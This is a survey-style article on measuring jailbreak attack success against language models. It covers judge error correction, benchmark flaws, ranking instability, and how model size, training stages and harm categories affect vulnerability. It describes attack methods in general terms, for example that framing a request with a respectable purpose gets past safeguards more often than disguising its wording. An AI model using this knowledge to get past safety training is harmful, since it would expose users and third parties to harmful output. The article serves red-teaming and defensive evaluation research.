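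Both measures have weaknesses. In the encoding test, Union Coverage allows 36 responses per goal while the best result allows one, so the gap between them mixes the benefit of varied settings with the benefit of more attempts. The paper has no control in which the best setting gets 36 attempts. VSM depends on how many useless settings the researchers try. On Qwen3 0.6B, 24 of the 36 encoding settings never worked. Leaving them out would raise the mean to about 21% and lower the VSM from 0.86 to 0.59, with no change in the attack. The full list of results by setting is more informative than either summary, and publishing it takes little extra work, since researchers have usually run the settings already.

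### Test questions that measure something else

Even a perfect judge can't produce a meaningful success rate from poor questions. Chu and colleagues wrote 160 requests meant to violate the usage policies of large AI companies, ten in each of 16 categories. In some categories, models answered 80% to 94% of the plain requests. Chouldechova and colleagues read the requests and found that many were harmless, so the high rates don't necessarily show that the models were very unsafe. One request in the adult content category, for example, asks for tips on using adult dating apps.

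They checked each request in the political category against the OpenAI policy that was probably in force during the study. The policy prohibited campaigning and lobbying, including campaign materials aimed at particular groups. Of the ten requests, one would clearly have broken the policy if answered, seven were borderline, and two were clearly acceptable. Many of the requests ask whether the model *can* do something, and a model that answers "yes, tell me more about your campaign" has not produced campaign material. In the sample answers that Chu and colleagues published, Llama 3 refused the clearly violating request.

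Chu and colleagues highlighted this category because jailbreaks succeeded on it more than 80% of the time against GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, even though OpenAI explicitly banned it. According to the audit, that conclusion is misleading because answering nine of the ten requests would not clearly have broken the policy.

Another problem with comparing categories is that nobody has matched the difficulty of their questions. A model may do worse on hate speech than on adult content only because the hate speech questions are harder to recognise as harmful. The comparison would be sound if the questions were sampled from real user requests, because it would then describe how the model behaves in actual use.

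A total score can also combine several different tendencies. In *Searching for "Harmful Refusal"*, Stewart, Botter and colleagues (2026) analysed the results of 81 language models on the 400 HarmBench requests in HELM Safety. If the score measured one general tendency to refuse harmful requests, a model's overall level of refusal and the difficulty of each request should be enough to predict which requests it would refuse. They fitted statistical models to 80% of the results and predicted the rest. The prediction error was 0.322 for the best statistical model with a single tendency, and 0.258 for one with separate tendencies for direct requests, requests set in a longer context, and requests for copyrighted text.

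Copyright accounts for 100 of the 400 requests, so a model that readily reproduces song lyrics and one that readily gives advice on chemical weapons could get the same score. Stewart and colleagues limit their conclusion to this group of models. A total score can still rank models roughly overall, but it can't show which model is safer on a particular kind of harm. On the other three HELM Safety datasets that might measure refusal, models passed 92% to 94% of the items on average, which leaves little room to tell the models apart.

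### How judge errors create false differences

Let the true positive rate, TPR, be the share of real successes that the judge recognises, and the false positive rate, FPR, the share of failures that it wrongly records as successes. With one response per goal, a fraction $a$ of the responses are real successes, and the judge counts TPR of them. The remaining $1-a$ are failures, and it counts FPR of those. The expected score is therefore

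$$\mathbb{E}[\mathrm{ASR}] = \mathrm{TPR}\cdot a + \mathrm{FPR}\cdot(1-a) = \mathrm{FPR} + (\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})\,a.$$

If the judge has the same error rates on two models with true success rates $a_A$ and $a_B$, the expected difference between their scores is $(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})(a_A - a_B)$. The errors shrink this gap, but as long as the judge does better than chance, they don't change which model has the higher expected score.

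Judge error rates that differ between the models are a bigger problem. In an example from Chouldechova and colleagues, attacks succeed on half of the goals for both models, and the judge is 80% accurate on each.

| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| True success rate | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| TPR | 0.76 | 0.90 |
| FPR | 0.16 | 0.30 |
| Judge accuracy | 0.80 | 0.80 |
| Expected score | 0.46 | 0.60 |

Model B appears much weaker only because the judge is more likely to label its responses harmful. Reporting the judge's accuracy would not reveal the problem, because accuracy is the same for both models.

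*Jailbreaking Leading Safety-Aligned LLMs with Simple Adaptive Attacks*, by Andriushchenko, Croce and Flammarion (2024), noted that its judges often misclassified one of Claude 2.1's safe behaviours as a harmful answer, an error they rarely made on other models. The paper also scored results with two judges. A rule-based judge gave success rates of 24% for Claude Haiku and 40% for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, while a judge based on ChatGPT reversed the order, with 64% and 36%.

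*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) provides larger-scale evidence, using human labels for 6,642 responses from four open-weight models under five attacks. On a subset with equal numbers of harmful and harmless responses, four commonly used judges did little better than chance. Accuracy also varied with the model being judged. On responses to plain requests, the HarmBench judge was right 45% of the time for Llama 3.1 8B and 58% for the largest Gemma model in the study.

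In one of the study's comparisons, an attack that makes up to 10,000 slightly altered attempts had the highest reported success rate. It had the lowest rate after the researchers multiplied each attack's rate by the judge's precision, which is the share of the judge's recorded successes that human labellers confirmed.

These results probably understate how accurate judges are in ordinary tests, because people labelled only responses that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. That left out the plain refusals that any judge would get right. The correction is also crude when an attack has many attempts. If ten flagged responses to a goal each have an independent 30% chance of being real successes, the chance that at least one is real is 97%, but multiplying by precision would give an estimate of only 30%. The study supports the claim that judge errors vary between attacks and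 models more strongly than it supports the corrected ranking.

### Correcting for the judge

If the error rates are known, the formula can run in reverse. Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2025), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, recommend an estimate that goes back to epidemiology in the 1970s. For a reported rate $r$,

$$\hat a = \frac{r - \mathrm{FPR}}{\mathrm{TPR} - \mathrm{FPR}}.$$

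For model A this gives $(0.46-0.16)/0.60 = 0.5$, and for model B $(0.60-0.30)/0.60 = 0.5$, so the false difference disappears.

Testers have to estimate the error rates from responses that people have labelled, and that adds uncertainty. With $n$ test responses, and $m_1$ real successes and $m_0$ failures among the labelled ones, the variance of the corrected rate is approximately

$$\frac{\dfrac{r(1-r)}{n} + (1-\hat a)^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{FPR}(1-\mathrm{FPR})}{m_0} + \hat a^2\,\dfrac{\mathrm{TPR}(1-\mathrm{TPR})}{m_1}}{(\mathrm{TPR}-\mathrm{FPR})^2}.$$

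A larger test shrinks only the first term. Suppose people label 200 of model B's responses, half of them real successes. Even with an unlimited number of test responses, the 95% interval for its corrected rate would run from about 0.41 to 0.59. A poor judge makes the rate much less certain because the denominator shrinks as TPR approaches FPR, so the uncertainty grows without limit.

To reduce labelling, testers might measure a judge's error rates on one model and reuse them for others. In the example, applying model A's error rates to model B's score gives $(0.60-0.16)/0.60 \approx 0.73$. This correction would widen the false gap between the models from 0.14 to 0.23.

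Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, found a real case of this in a general knowledge test. On biology questions, one judge's TPR minus its FPR was 0.38 for a Qwen model but only 0.09 for a Gemma model. Reusing error rates on these questions led to a confident but wrong conclusion about which model was better. The test did not involve jailbreaks, but the same arithmetic applies, and the human labels in *A Coin Flip for Safety* suggest that judges of harmful responses are at least as inconsistent between models. Testers therefore need some labelled responses from every model they compare, at least to check that the error rates are similar.

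### How far rankings change

In a single experiment, Nguyen and colleagues tested how much these choices matter. They ran eight attacks on Llama 2 7B, Vicuna 7B and Qwen3 8B, using 50 harmful requests and three judges. The first judge is a keyword check that counts any response without a listed refusal phrase as a success. The second is a classifier trained on human preferences that gives each response a risk score. The third, Qwen3 30B, follows StrongREJECT's instructions and scores how specific and convincing each response is.

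| Attack | Keyword judge | Classifier | Qwen3 judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Translation into less common languages | 96.0% | 62.7% | 2.7% |
| Persuasion | 62.0% | 6.7% | 52.7% |
| Nested fiction | 66.0% | 0% | 37.3% |
| Average of all eight attacks | 68.3% | 20.0% | 26.8% |

Translation ranked first under the keyword judge and the classifier but last under the Qwen3 judge. The researchers read the 50 Vicuna responses that the classifier's selection step had chosen and found that 31 merely translated the request back into English. These responses contain no refusal, but they don't help an attacker. The classifier was far harsher than the Qwen3 judge on persuasion and far more lenient on translation, so the judges differ in more than strictness.

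The number of attempts could also reverse a ranking. On Vicuna, the Qwen3 judge gave a rewriting attack a success rate of 64% and nested fiction 32%. When the researchers cut the rewriting attack from five parallel searches to one and raised nested fiction from one response per goal to five, the rewriting attack fell to 16% and nested fiction rose to 66%. Cutting the searches reduced both the rewriting attack's starting points and its attempts, so the experiment can't separate the two effects.

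Under all three judges, however, Vicuna was the most vulnerable model on average across the attacks, followed by Qwen3 and then Llama 2. So the study undermines rankings of attacks much more than rankings of models, at least for models this far apart. The study is also small, with only one run of each experiment. It did not formally check the Qwen3 judge against human labels, although an informal review of some responses the judge had counted as successes mostly supported its verdicts. Two of the attacks used the same Qwen3 model to write or select their prompts, which could have raised their success rates under that judge.

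Khan and Hadfield-Menell (2026), in *Safety Benchmarks as Measurement Instruments*, tested which model rankings are stable by running every combination of questions and scoring methods from five safety benchmarks on 13 open-weight models. Each model answered each question once, and all five methods scored that same answer, so any difference between its scores came from the scoring method. On one benchmark's questions, the unsafe rate was 0.97 with the benchmark's own scoring method and about 0.12 with JailbreakBench's.

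Changing the scoring method typically moved a model's unsafe rate more (median standard deviation 0.155) than changing the questions did (0.099). This held for 8 of the 13 models, and the researchers call the result suggestive because their sample is small. The rankings changed mostly in the middle. A Gemma model was always among the three safest, and two models whose refusals had been deliberately removed were always among the four least safe, but the rank of a model adapted for finance varied across nine places depending on the benchmark. Published scores are therefore fairly useful for identifying very safe and very unsafe models, but poor for comparing those in between, where buyers and regulators are most likely to need help.

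*Jailbreak Foundry* (2026) describes a system that rebuilt 30 published attacks. Its success rates differed from those in the original papers by an average of only 0.26 percentage points, because higher and lower results nearly cancelled out. Ignoring direction, the typical gap was 5.7 points, and the largest was 20. A success rate can thus be repeatable under its original conditions but not comparable with another paper's rate. For example, rerunning the comparison between one response and 392 would probably give similar numbers.

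### Remedies, and tests that need no rate

Chouldechova and colleagues ask researchers to state exactly what they are measuring, compare only quantities that mean the same thing, check that answering each request would be harmful, and report the judge's error rates separately for each model and jailbreak. Nguyen and colleagues recommend giving plain requests as many attempts as the attack and using a different judge for the final score from the one that guided the attack. They also recommend plotting the success rate against the number of attempts, which would let readers compare two attacks at the same number of attempts.

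Most of this takes little effort if researchers save every response. Doing it later from published results is often impossible, because a total doesn't show which attempts succeeded on which goals. Chouldechova and colleagues had to run new experiments for that reason. Checking the judge takes more work. A study the size of Chu and colleagues', with 17 jailbreaks on eight models, has 136 combinations. At 200 human labels each, it would need 27,200 labels, about four times as many as *A Coin Flip for Safety* collected. Researchers could reduce the number by labelling a smaller sample first and adding labels only where the judge's errors seem to differ.

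Chouldechova and colleagues apply these standards only when someone counts failures and uses the count to say that one model is safer than another. Much red-teaming serves instead as an "existence proof", in which testers look for failures that nobody had thought of. They don't need a representative list of goals or a success rate for that.

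## Controlled experiments on what makes a model easier to break

A developer can't work out what to fix from an overall success rate, because it mixes the effects of the model's size and training, the kind of attack, the subject of the request and the number of attempts. In a controlled experiment, researchers change one of these factors and hold the others as steady as they can. Few jailbreak studies manage this completely, because developers rarely release two models that differ in only one respect.

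### Counting an attack's computation

*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) compares attacks by the computation they use, because a step of one attack can take many times more computation than a step of another. It measures computation in TFLOPs, or trillions of arithmetic operations. A model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token it processes, so the computation in a step depends on the sizes of the models involved and the length of the text.

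Each trial takes one attack goal and queries the target model until the attack succeeds or reaches a limit of $\lambda$ queries. With $N$ trials, let $n_i(\lambda)$ be the number of queries that trial $i$ makes under that limit, and $c_{it}$ the cost of query $t$. Then

$$R(\lambda) = \frac{\text{trials that succeed within } \lambda \text{ queries}}{N}, \qquad C(\lambda) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\sum_{t=1}^{n_i(\lambda)} c_{it}.$$

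The risk-compute curve plots $R$ against $C$ as the limit rises. The compute to 50% success is the average cost at the first limit where at least half of the trials succeed:

$$C_{50} = \min_\lambda\,\{\,C(\lambda) : R(\lambda) \ge 0.5\,\}.$$

Suppose a test has four goals and each query takes 10 TFLOPs. The attack achieves one goal on the first query, another on the second query, and never achieves the other two. With a limit of two queries per goal, the attack succeeds on half of the goals and uses an average of $(10+20+20+20)/4 = 17.5$ TFLOPs per goal. The average includes the compute used on failed goals, as it would for a real attacker.

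The experiments covered ten open-weight models with 0.5 to 8 billion parameters, using 200 HarmBench goals, up to ten queries per goal and ten random seeds. They used three kinds of attack. The template attack inserts the request into a randomly chosen prewritten prompt. In iterative refinement, a second language model rewrites the request after each failure. The gradient-based attack uses the target model's parameters to search for a string to add to the request, testing 128 candidates at each step.

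Iterative refinement had a success rate of 0.97 after ten queries against both the 3B (3 billion parameter) and 7B versions of Qwen2.5. Reaching 50% success took 33.9 TFLOPs on the 3B model and 38.9 on the 7B model. The two models therefore differ in compute despite having the same success rate, but the difference is only 15% and may just be the extra computation needed to run the larger model.

The paper also reports an "average efficiency" in risk per TFLOP, but its printed formula divides the area under the curve by the total computation, which gives an average risk. The compute needed to reach 50% success is therefore easier to interpret.

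The models are small and have no filters, and ten queries is a short attack. If an attack doesn't reach 50% within ten queries, the paper lists its cost as infinite, though an eleventh query might have been enough. Each attack also ran in only one configuration, and Maple and colleagues found that changing an attack's settings alone can change its success rate severalfold.

A more serious weakness is that the judge receives the rewritten request instead of the original goal. In one example from the paper, the attacking model turned a request about pirated downloads into one about sharing open-source software, and the judge counted the ordinary, legal answer as a success. The success rates for iterative refinement are therefore probably too high.

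### Model size

The effect of model size in the Qwen2.5 family depended heavily on the attack. The table shows the compute needed to reach 50% success, in TFLOPs, with the success rate after ten queries in brackets.

| Model | Gradient-based | Iterative refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5 0.5B | 20.0 (99%) | 15.5 (99%) | 8.2 (99%) |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 173.7 (81%) | 33.9 (97%) | 13.4 (98%) |
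| Qwen2.5 7B | 399.7 (73%) | 38.9 (97%) | 22.8 (94%) |

The gradient-based attack costs about 20 times as much on the largest model as on the smallest, while templates cost only 2.8 times as much. The ratios were almost the same with JailbreakBench's goals (19.8 and 2.7), though some of those goals come from HarmBench. Ehghaghi and colleagues conclude that a larger model gives strong protection against expensive attacks but little against cheap ones.

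The point about attacks that need little computation is convincing, since templates still achieved 94% of the goals on the 7B model. Much of the 20-fold rise would appear even if the 7B model were no harder to break, because it has about 15 times as many parameters as the 0.5B model and takes about 15 times as much computation to run. The fall in the success rate from 99% to 73% is better evidence of resistance.

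The compute figures for the templates have a different problem, because they include the judge, an 8B model that reads every response. When the target is a 0.5B model, the judge accounts for nearly all of the compute. Adding this fixed amount to the totals for both small and large models shrinks the ratio between them, which explains part of the difference between 20-fold and 2.8-fold.

*Jailbreaks Are Global or Regional?* (Pal, 2026) covered a much wider range of sizes, from 0.5 to 671 billion parameters. Twelve models each received 400 harmful requests, first in plain form and then inside published jailbreak templates. With templates, the success rate was 70.8% for Qwen2.5 0.5B, 51.2% for the 7B version and 12.6% for the 72B version. In the Llama family, it fell from 65.6% at 1B to 17.4% at 70B.

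Templates broke two of these models, both Qwen2.5, on 99% and 94% of goals in *Risk Under Pressure*. Much of the difference is probably due to the number of attempts, since Pal allowed only one. A large difference in model size can therefore matter a lot when an attacker tries once but hardly at all when they try ten times.

Several factors other than size varied in Pal's comparison. The small models ran locally in compressed form, while the large ones ran on hosted services with different randomness settings. The larger models also tended to be newer or to have had better safety training. The paper acknowledges that running one model both ways would have helped separate these effects.

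The judge also agreed less with a human reviewer on the more vulnerable models. As a check, Pal subtracted every incoherent answer from the success rates. This left an average of about 40% for five of the six small models and 16% for the large ones. The sixth small model, Phi-3.5-mini, breaks the trend. It has 3.8 billion parameters and a success rate of 25.4% before the subtraction, less than half that of Llama 3.2 3B. By the paper's own figures, the subtraction would leave it at 16.2%, against 36% to 44% for the other small models, although Pal says its lead doesn't survive the check. Mixtral 8x7B, with 47 billion parameters, breaks the trend in the other direction at 41.0%. It uses only about 13 billion of those parameters for each token, and it is the oldest model in the study.

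Results on size from other studies conflict. HarmBench found no link between size and robustness within model families from 7B to 70B parameters. *A Comprehensive Security Analysis of Jailbreak Resilience in GPT and DeepSeek Models* (Wu, Li and colleagues, 2025) found that gradient-based attacks worked better on larger models. According to Pal, the success rate in that study rose from about 33% at 1.5B to 55% at 32B. In *JailBound* (2026), the most vulnerable models in three families were mid-sized, at 14B, 9B and 12B. *Systematic Evaluation of Adversarial Jailbreaking Attacks and Defenses* (2026) reports a correlation of −0.64 between size and attack success rate, but with only seven models this could easily be chance.

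The best-supported claim is that models with fewer than about 3 billion parameters are usually easy to break with templates. Above that size, parameter count is a weak predictor of how easily a model breaks if its training is unknown.

### How much a known template adds

Wrapping requests in templates raised the success rate by 59.0 percentage points on Qwen2.5 0.5B and by 10.8 points on the 72B version. This makes the small model look far more sensitive to templates, but the two models started from different rates, 11.8% and 1.8%. Pal therefore compares log-odds. For a success rate $p$, the odds are $p/(1-p)$, and the shift from a plain rate $p_1$ to a wrapped rate $p_2$ is

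$$s = \ln\frac{p_2}{1-p_2} - \ln\frac{p_1}{1-p_1}.$$

Adding 2 to the log-odds multiplies the odds by $e^2 \approx 7.39$. A success rate of 5% corresponds to odds of $0.05/0.95 \approx 0.053$. Multiplying by 7.39 gives odds of 0.389, which is a success rate of $0.389/1.389 \approx 28\%$. The same shift can add a very different number of percentage points for a model with a different starting rate.

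| Plain success rate | After adding 2 to the log-odds | Increase in points |
|---|---|---|
| 1% | 7% | 6 |
| 5% | 28% | 23 |
| 15% | 57% | 42 |
| 50% | 88% | 38 |

MLCommons' Resilience Gap is a difference in percentage points, so it has this problem too.

The shift varied much less across the twelve models than the increase in percentage points did, but it still ranged widely, from 1.7 to 2.9. A shift of 1.7 raises a starting rate of 5% to 22%, and a shift of 2.9 raises it to 49%. The plain and wrapped tests ranked the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.96. In this study, then, a plain test was good for identifying the weaker models but very poor for predicting how often templates would break them.

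The shifts for the large models are uncertain because their plain rates were so low that a few mistakes by the judge could account for them. Small models shifted by 0.33 more on average. If the judge wrongly flagged 1% of failures as successes and missed 10% of successes, the corrected difference would be 0.03.

Pal also tested whether a user's apparent location matters by sending the same requests through Tokyo, Mumbai, San Francisco, Moscow and Berlin. The differences between cities were no larger than chance would produce. The test was weak because it would have missed a shift smaller than about 5 to 8 points in a single city. Requests to three of the four models also went through a gateway that may have hidden the city from the company running the model.

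### Training stages

The developers of Tulu 3, an open-weight family, released a version from each stage of training, which gives researchers an unusually clean comparison. All the versions have 8 billion parameters. The base model learned only to continue text. The first aligned version also learned from example answers, including refusals, in a stage called supervised fine-tuning. The next version learned from people's or models' preferences between pairs of answers. The last learned through reinforcement learning, with rewards for answers a program can check, such as solutions to mathematics problems. The table gives Ehghaghi and colleagues' attack success rates after ten queries.

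| Latest training stage | Gradient-based | Iterative refinement | Templates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| Example answers | 31% | 42% | 50% |
| Preferences | 52% | 75% | 67% |
| Checkable rewards | 54% | 79% | 90% |

The first aligned version was the hardest to break with every attack, and the finished model was the easiest of the three aligned versions. Since developers normally release the last version, a safety test on an earlier one could be badly out of date by launch. Ehghaghi and colleagues suggest that the preference data covered too few attacks and that rewards for checkable answers did little to reinforce refusals, but they did not test these explanations.

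A second family shows a similar but weaker pattern. *Evaluation and Restoration of Safety in Reasoning-Tuned LLMs* (2026) measured how often twelve versions of the 7B model OLMo 3 gave unsafe answers. On one benchmark, the rate for the general-purpose line fell from 39.0% in the base model to 3.0% after training on example answers, and was 3.9% in the finished model. On another, it fell from 35.4% to 4.8% and ended at 9.8%. Preference training raised the rate in both this line and the reasoning line. But later training did not always leave a model less safe. On the first benchmark, the reasoning line's rate was 8.9% in its first aligned version and 7.6% in the finished model.

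Training stages with the same name can have different effects because their data can differ so much. *Breaking the Safety-Capability Tradeoff* (2025) found that training with checkable rewards left harmfulness almost unchanged, while further training on example answers made it significantly worse. The second finding concerns models that had already had safety training and then learned other tasks from examples, which would explain the apparent conflict with the Tulu 3 results. Earlier training also matters. *Similar Models Learn Differently* (2026) compared two versions of a model that differed only in the last part of their initial text training, which included safety material for one of them. That version refused less often after learning from examples, but its refusal rate fell less during preference training, and it ended up refusing more often than the other version.

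Even training aimed directly at safety can make a model more vulnerable to some attacks. Ehghaghi and colleagues compared Qwen3 4B with a version that had extra reinforcement learning for safety. The extra training cut the success rate of iterative refinement from 98% to 75% and barely changed the rate for templates, but it raised the rate for the gradient-based attack from 36% to 67%. The team attributes the increase to the training data, which contained attacks in natural language and nothing like the strings the gradient-based attack produces. That could explain why the training didn't help against this attack, but not why it made the model more vulnerable to it.

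### Kinds of harm

Against the version of Qwen3 4B with extra safety training, templates needed about five times as much compute to reach 50% success on harassment, the hardest harm category, as on cybercrime, the easiest. On JailbreakBench the range was about threefold, and different categories were hardest and easiest, partly because the two benchmarks divide harm differently.

Models seem less resistant to cybercrime requests in other studies too. Pal found that, for 10 of 12 models, templates succeeded more often on cybercrime and fraud than on misinformation or weapons of mass destruction. On Qwen2.5 0.5B, the success rates were 88.3% for cybercrime and 54.4% for weapons. Developers may have put more safety training into weapons, or requests about weapons may be easier to recognise as harmful. Many questions about computer security are legitimate, so a model that refused them all would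 be useless to people who defend networks. With about 80 requests per category, differences of a few percentage points are not meaningful, and most of the differences for the most resistant models are that small.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026) suggests that testing a model without attacks can exaggerate the differences between categories. Without an attack, the rate of unsafe responses ranged from 1.56% for violent crimes to 20.31% for sexual content. Under attack, the range was only 14.78% to 22.66%. Sexual content was the one category whose rate fell, to 17.67%. A developer who used the results without attacks to decide where to add protection would have ranked violent crimes last, although attacks raised that category's rate by 15 points, the largest increase of any category.

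### Which safeguard failed

Software security already had standard ways of breaking a vulnerability into separate factors when jailbreaks appeared. The best known, the Common Vulnerability Scoring System, rates factors such as how an attacker reaches the system, how difficult the attack is and how much it damages confidentiality. *On the Validity of Traditional Vulnerability Scoring Systems for Adversarial Attacks* (Mansour Bahar and Wazan, December 2024) tested this system and three others on 56 published attacks on language models, including jailbreaks, data poisoning and model theft. The scores barely varied between attacks, so they were little help in deciding which to address first.

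The researchers attribute the similar scores to factors that assume a technical failure, such as a data breach, although a jailbreak may cause harm without one. That is plausible, but their method could also have made the scores more alike. Three language models rated each factor, and the researchers averaged and rounded the ratings before checking the reasoning by hand. More recent severity scales, such as Anthropic's draft, use factors written for jailbreaks.

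In *Stop Testing Attacks, Start Diagnosing Defenses*, Dhahbi and Thimmaraju (2026) ask which safeguard an attack gets past. Their Four-Checkpoint Framework sorts safeguards by whether they check the request or the answer, and by whether they look for harmful wording or harmful purpose. The researchers designed 13 techniques, each aimed at one of these four types of safeguard, and tested them with 81 harmful requests on GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, which newer models have since replaced.

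A judge graded each answer from 0 (full refusal) to 3 (full compliance). The weighted success rate is the average grade divided by 3.

| Safeguard the technique targets | GPT-5 | Claude Sonnet 4 | Gemini 2.5 Pro |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (plain request) | 7% | 7% | 21% |
| Wording of the request | 10% | 8% | 22% |
| Purpose of the request | 62% | 45% | 72% |
| Wording of the answer | 87% | 51% | 78% |
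| Purpose of the answer | 82% | 80% | 78% |

Giving a request a respectable purpose made the attack far more likely to succeed. Disguising its wording made little difference, and two of the three disguises worked less well than asking plainly. This fits the idea of mismatched generalization, with models recognising harmful words more reliably than harmful intentions.

The high rates in the last two rows are weaker evidence about safeguards on answers. Those techniques also gave the request a respectable purpose, so they tested two kinds of safeguard at once, and their success can't be attributed to a weakness in just one. The researchers present the four checkpoints as a way to organise tests, not as a description of how the systems work. Refusal training affects everything a model does, and the researchers couldn't see whether the companies ran separate checks at each point.

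Across all the tests, the weighted rate was 52.7%, while only 22.6% of answers complied fully. The researchers take this gap as a sign that binary scores miss a great deal of leaked information. Some of the gap is real, but the judge was given only the harm category, not the original request. If a technique turns a request for help with a crime into a question about detecting it, the answer may be ordinary safety advice, and the judge can't check whether it would help achieve the original goal. The judge, Claude Sonnet 4, was also one of the three models tested.

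*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* reports the highest success rates for role-play, templates and structured wrappers. It leaves out its deceptive framing category because of a problem with the judge, so it can't show how that category compares with the others.

### Predicting vulnerability from ordinary answers

A developer who knew how similar models had performed could perhaps skip most of a stress test. Helm, Liu and Yang (2026), in *Jailbreak susceptibility prediction and mitigation via the behavioral geometry of models*, tried this on 82 models from 24 providers. They gave every model the same questions and converted each answer into a list of numbers that represents its meaning. If $\mu_{aj}$ is model $a$'s average list for question $j$, the distance between models $a$ and $b$ over $m$ questions is

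$$D_{ab} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\lVert \mu_{aj}-\mu_{bj}\rVert^2}.$$

These distances give a map on which models with similar answers are close together. The researchers predict a new model's success rate from its position on the map, then combine that prediction with the share of sample questions the model failed to refuse.

One study repeatedly held out 29 models and tried to predict which quarter was most vulnerable. Predictions based on ten of the full test's 2,622 questions scored 0.84, and those based on fifty scored 0.94, where 1 is perfect and guessing would score about 0.25.

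The map accounts for only part of the combined prediction's performance. With fifty questions, the combined prediction gave 84% of its weight to the model's own failures, so it was mostly an ordinary small stress test. The map helped most with five questions or fewer. With five, the map alone scored 0.67, compared with 0.59 for the model's own failures.

More surprisingly, harmless questions were about as useful for building the map as a typical category of harmful ones. A model's general manner of answering is apparently related to how easily it breaks. This would make a simple first check, but the method depends on having already tested similar models and could easily misjudge a model with a new kind of safeguard. The main results also come from a keyword judge, although a language model judge ranked the models similarly.

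Helm and colleagues then varied only the system prompt, the text a developer places before every conversation, on one small Gemma model. Across 100 system prompts, the attack success rate ranged from 22% to 80%. That range is about as wide as the difference between Qwen2.5 0.5B and 72B in Pal's study, though the two studies used different judges and attacks. A test of a bare model may therefore be a poor guide to how easily a product that adds its own instructions can be broken.

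### Whether a second training run would break the same way

These comparisons all attribute a model's weaknesses to its size, data and training method. But training also involves chance. Developers start from random parameters and shuffle the data, so rerunning the process gives a different model. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, measured how much this randomness affects a model's weaknesses.

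The researchers took models with 1 billion parameters trained on 25 collections of text, with three separate training runs per collection. They gave two copies of each model the same safety training, with the examples in a different order, which produced 150 models. Each model responded to each of 3,212 jailbreak prompts 20 times. For every pair of models, the researchers calculated how closely the two models' non-refusal rates matched from prompt to prompt.

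| What the two models share | Average correlation |
|---|---|
| The same initial training run | 0.984 |
| The same training text, but different runs | 0.811 |
| Neither | 0.779 |

Repeating the initial training on the same text had almost as much effect on which jailbreaks worked as training on different text. The most effective of 91 jailbreak templates on one model was also the most effective on its counterpart from another run only 27% of the time. The figure was 67% when the models shared a run and differed only in the order of their safety training. When one template led another by 10 to 20 percentage points on one model, the order reversed on a model from another run about a quarter of the time.

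A jailbreak template's general strength carries over fairly well between training runs, but the exact combinations of template and request that break a model are mostly specific to one run. For one set of prompts, Chang and colleagues estimated the average strength of each template and the average difficulty of each request, then subtracted both to isolate cases where a template works unusually well or badly on a particular request. Removing the averages widened the gap between the correlations for models from the same run and those for models from different runs, from 0.210 to 0.525. This matters for any test that assembles jailbreaks from components, as FAR.AI's does.

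The choice of training text accounted for 49% of the variation in overall failure rate between models, the initial training run for 32%, and the order of the safety training for 19%. These shares are rough, and the interval for training text runs from 12% to 70%. In nearly a quarter of comparisons between two text collections, testing one model trained on each ranked the collections in the opposite order from testing six models trained on each.

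The intervals researchers publish usually don't include variation between training runs. *Risk Under Pressure* ran each attack with ten random seeds, which shows how much the results depend on the attacker's luck, but each size of Qwen2.5 comes from a single training run. Luck in training might explain a difference of a few points in success rate, but is unlikely to explain a 20-fold difference in cost. The comparison between stages of Tulu 3 is sounder because all the versions descend from the same run, though another run might lose more or less of its resistance in the later stages.

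Chang and colleagues measured refusals, not whether the answers were harmful, and their judge missed many refusals. Hand-written labels for four of the models still showed a clear difference between runs. Nobody has repeated the experiment on larger models. It requires several complete training runs on the same text, and a single run at 7 billion parameters took about 15,000 GPU-hours in an earlier study that Chang and colleagues cite.

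## Estimating the worst case from a limited number of attempts

The experiments so far measured how models respond to the attacks that researchers chose to run. A developer deciding whether to release a model also needs to know the worst case. Failed attacks can't establish this, because nobody can try every attack and an untried one might work.

### Bounds from above and below

Chen, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *Towards the Worst-case Robustness of Large Language Models*, approach this by finding bounds on worst-case robustness, which here means the share of harmful requests that a defended model would still refuse under the strongest attack of a given kind. If one attack of that kind gets the model to comply with 90 of 100 requests, worst-case robustness on those requests is at most 10%, because the strongest attack would succeed on at least as many. Attacks therefore give an upper bound,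 but a lower bound needs a mathematical proof that covers every allowed attack, including ones nobody has thought of.

A stronger attack gives a tighter upper bound on robustness. Chen and colleagues built a strong attack that has full access to the model and its defence, and searches for 20 tokens to add to a request that make the model comply. They ran it on 50 harmful requests and three open-weight models of 7 to 8 billion parameters. Four of the defences, including a filter for unnatural-looking text and a safety reminder, were deterministic, meaning that they always treat the same input the same way. Robustness was 0% in 11 of the 12 combinations of model and deterministic defence, and 2% in the other. When the attacker had no access to the defence and prepared the same attack on the undefended model, robustness in those 12 combinations was between 70% and 100%.

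A further test on one model shows how easily a weak attack can make a defence look stronger than it is. With a shorter search, the attack succeeded 88.0% of the time when the researchers aimed it at the whole system, including the filter, and 8.0% of the time when they aimed it at the model alone. A tester who left the filter out of the search would have concluded that the filter worked.

The near-zero figures are probably a little exaggerated, because the judge was a keyword check for refusals. Most real attackers also lack this much access to a closed system. But the figures show that these defences are unreliable against someone who has it.

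Three defences that randomly alter the input before the model reads it appeared much more robust, at 62% to 88%. Chen and colleagues expect the true robustness to be much lower. The random changes give the search inconsistent feedback, so it may miss attacks that exist, and twenty free tokens are enough to change what a request appears to mean.

### A guarantee from random changes

For defences of this random kind, a technique called randomized smoothing can supply a lower bound. Chen and colleagues apply it to a detector, a program that reads a request $x$ and gives it a harm score $f$ between 0 and 1. The system makes many copies of the request and hides each token in each copy with probability $\beta$. The detector scores every copy, and the system blocks the request if the average score is at least some threshold $\tau$. For a random copy $z$, the average is

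$$g(x) = \mathbb{E}[f(z)].$$

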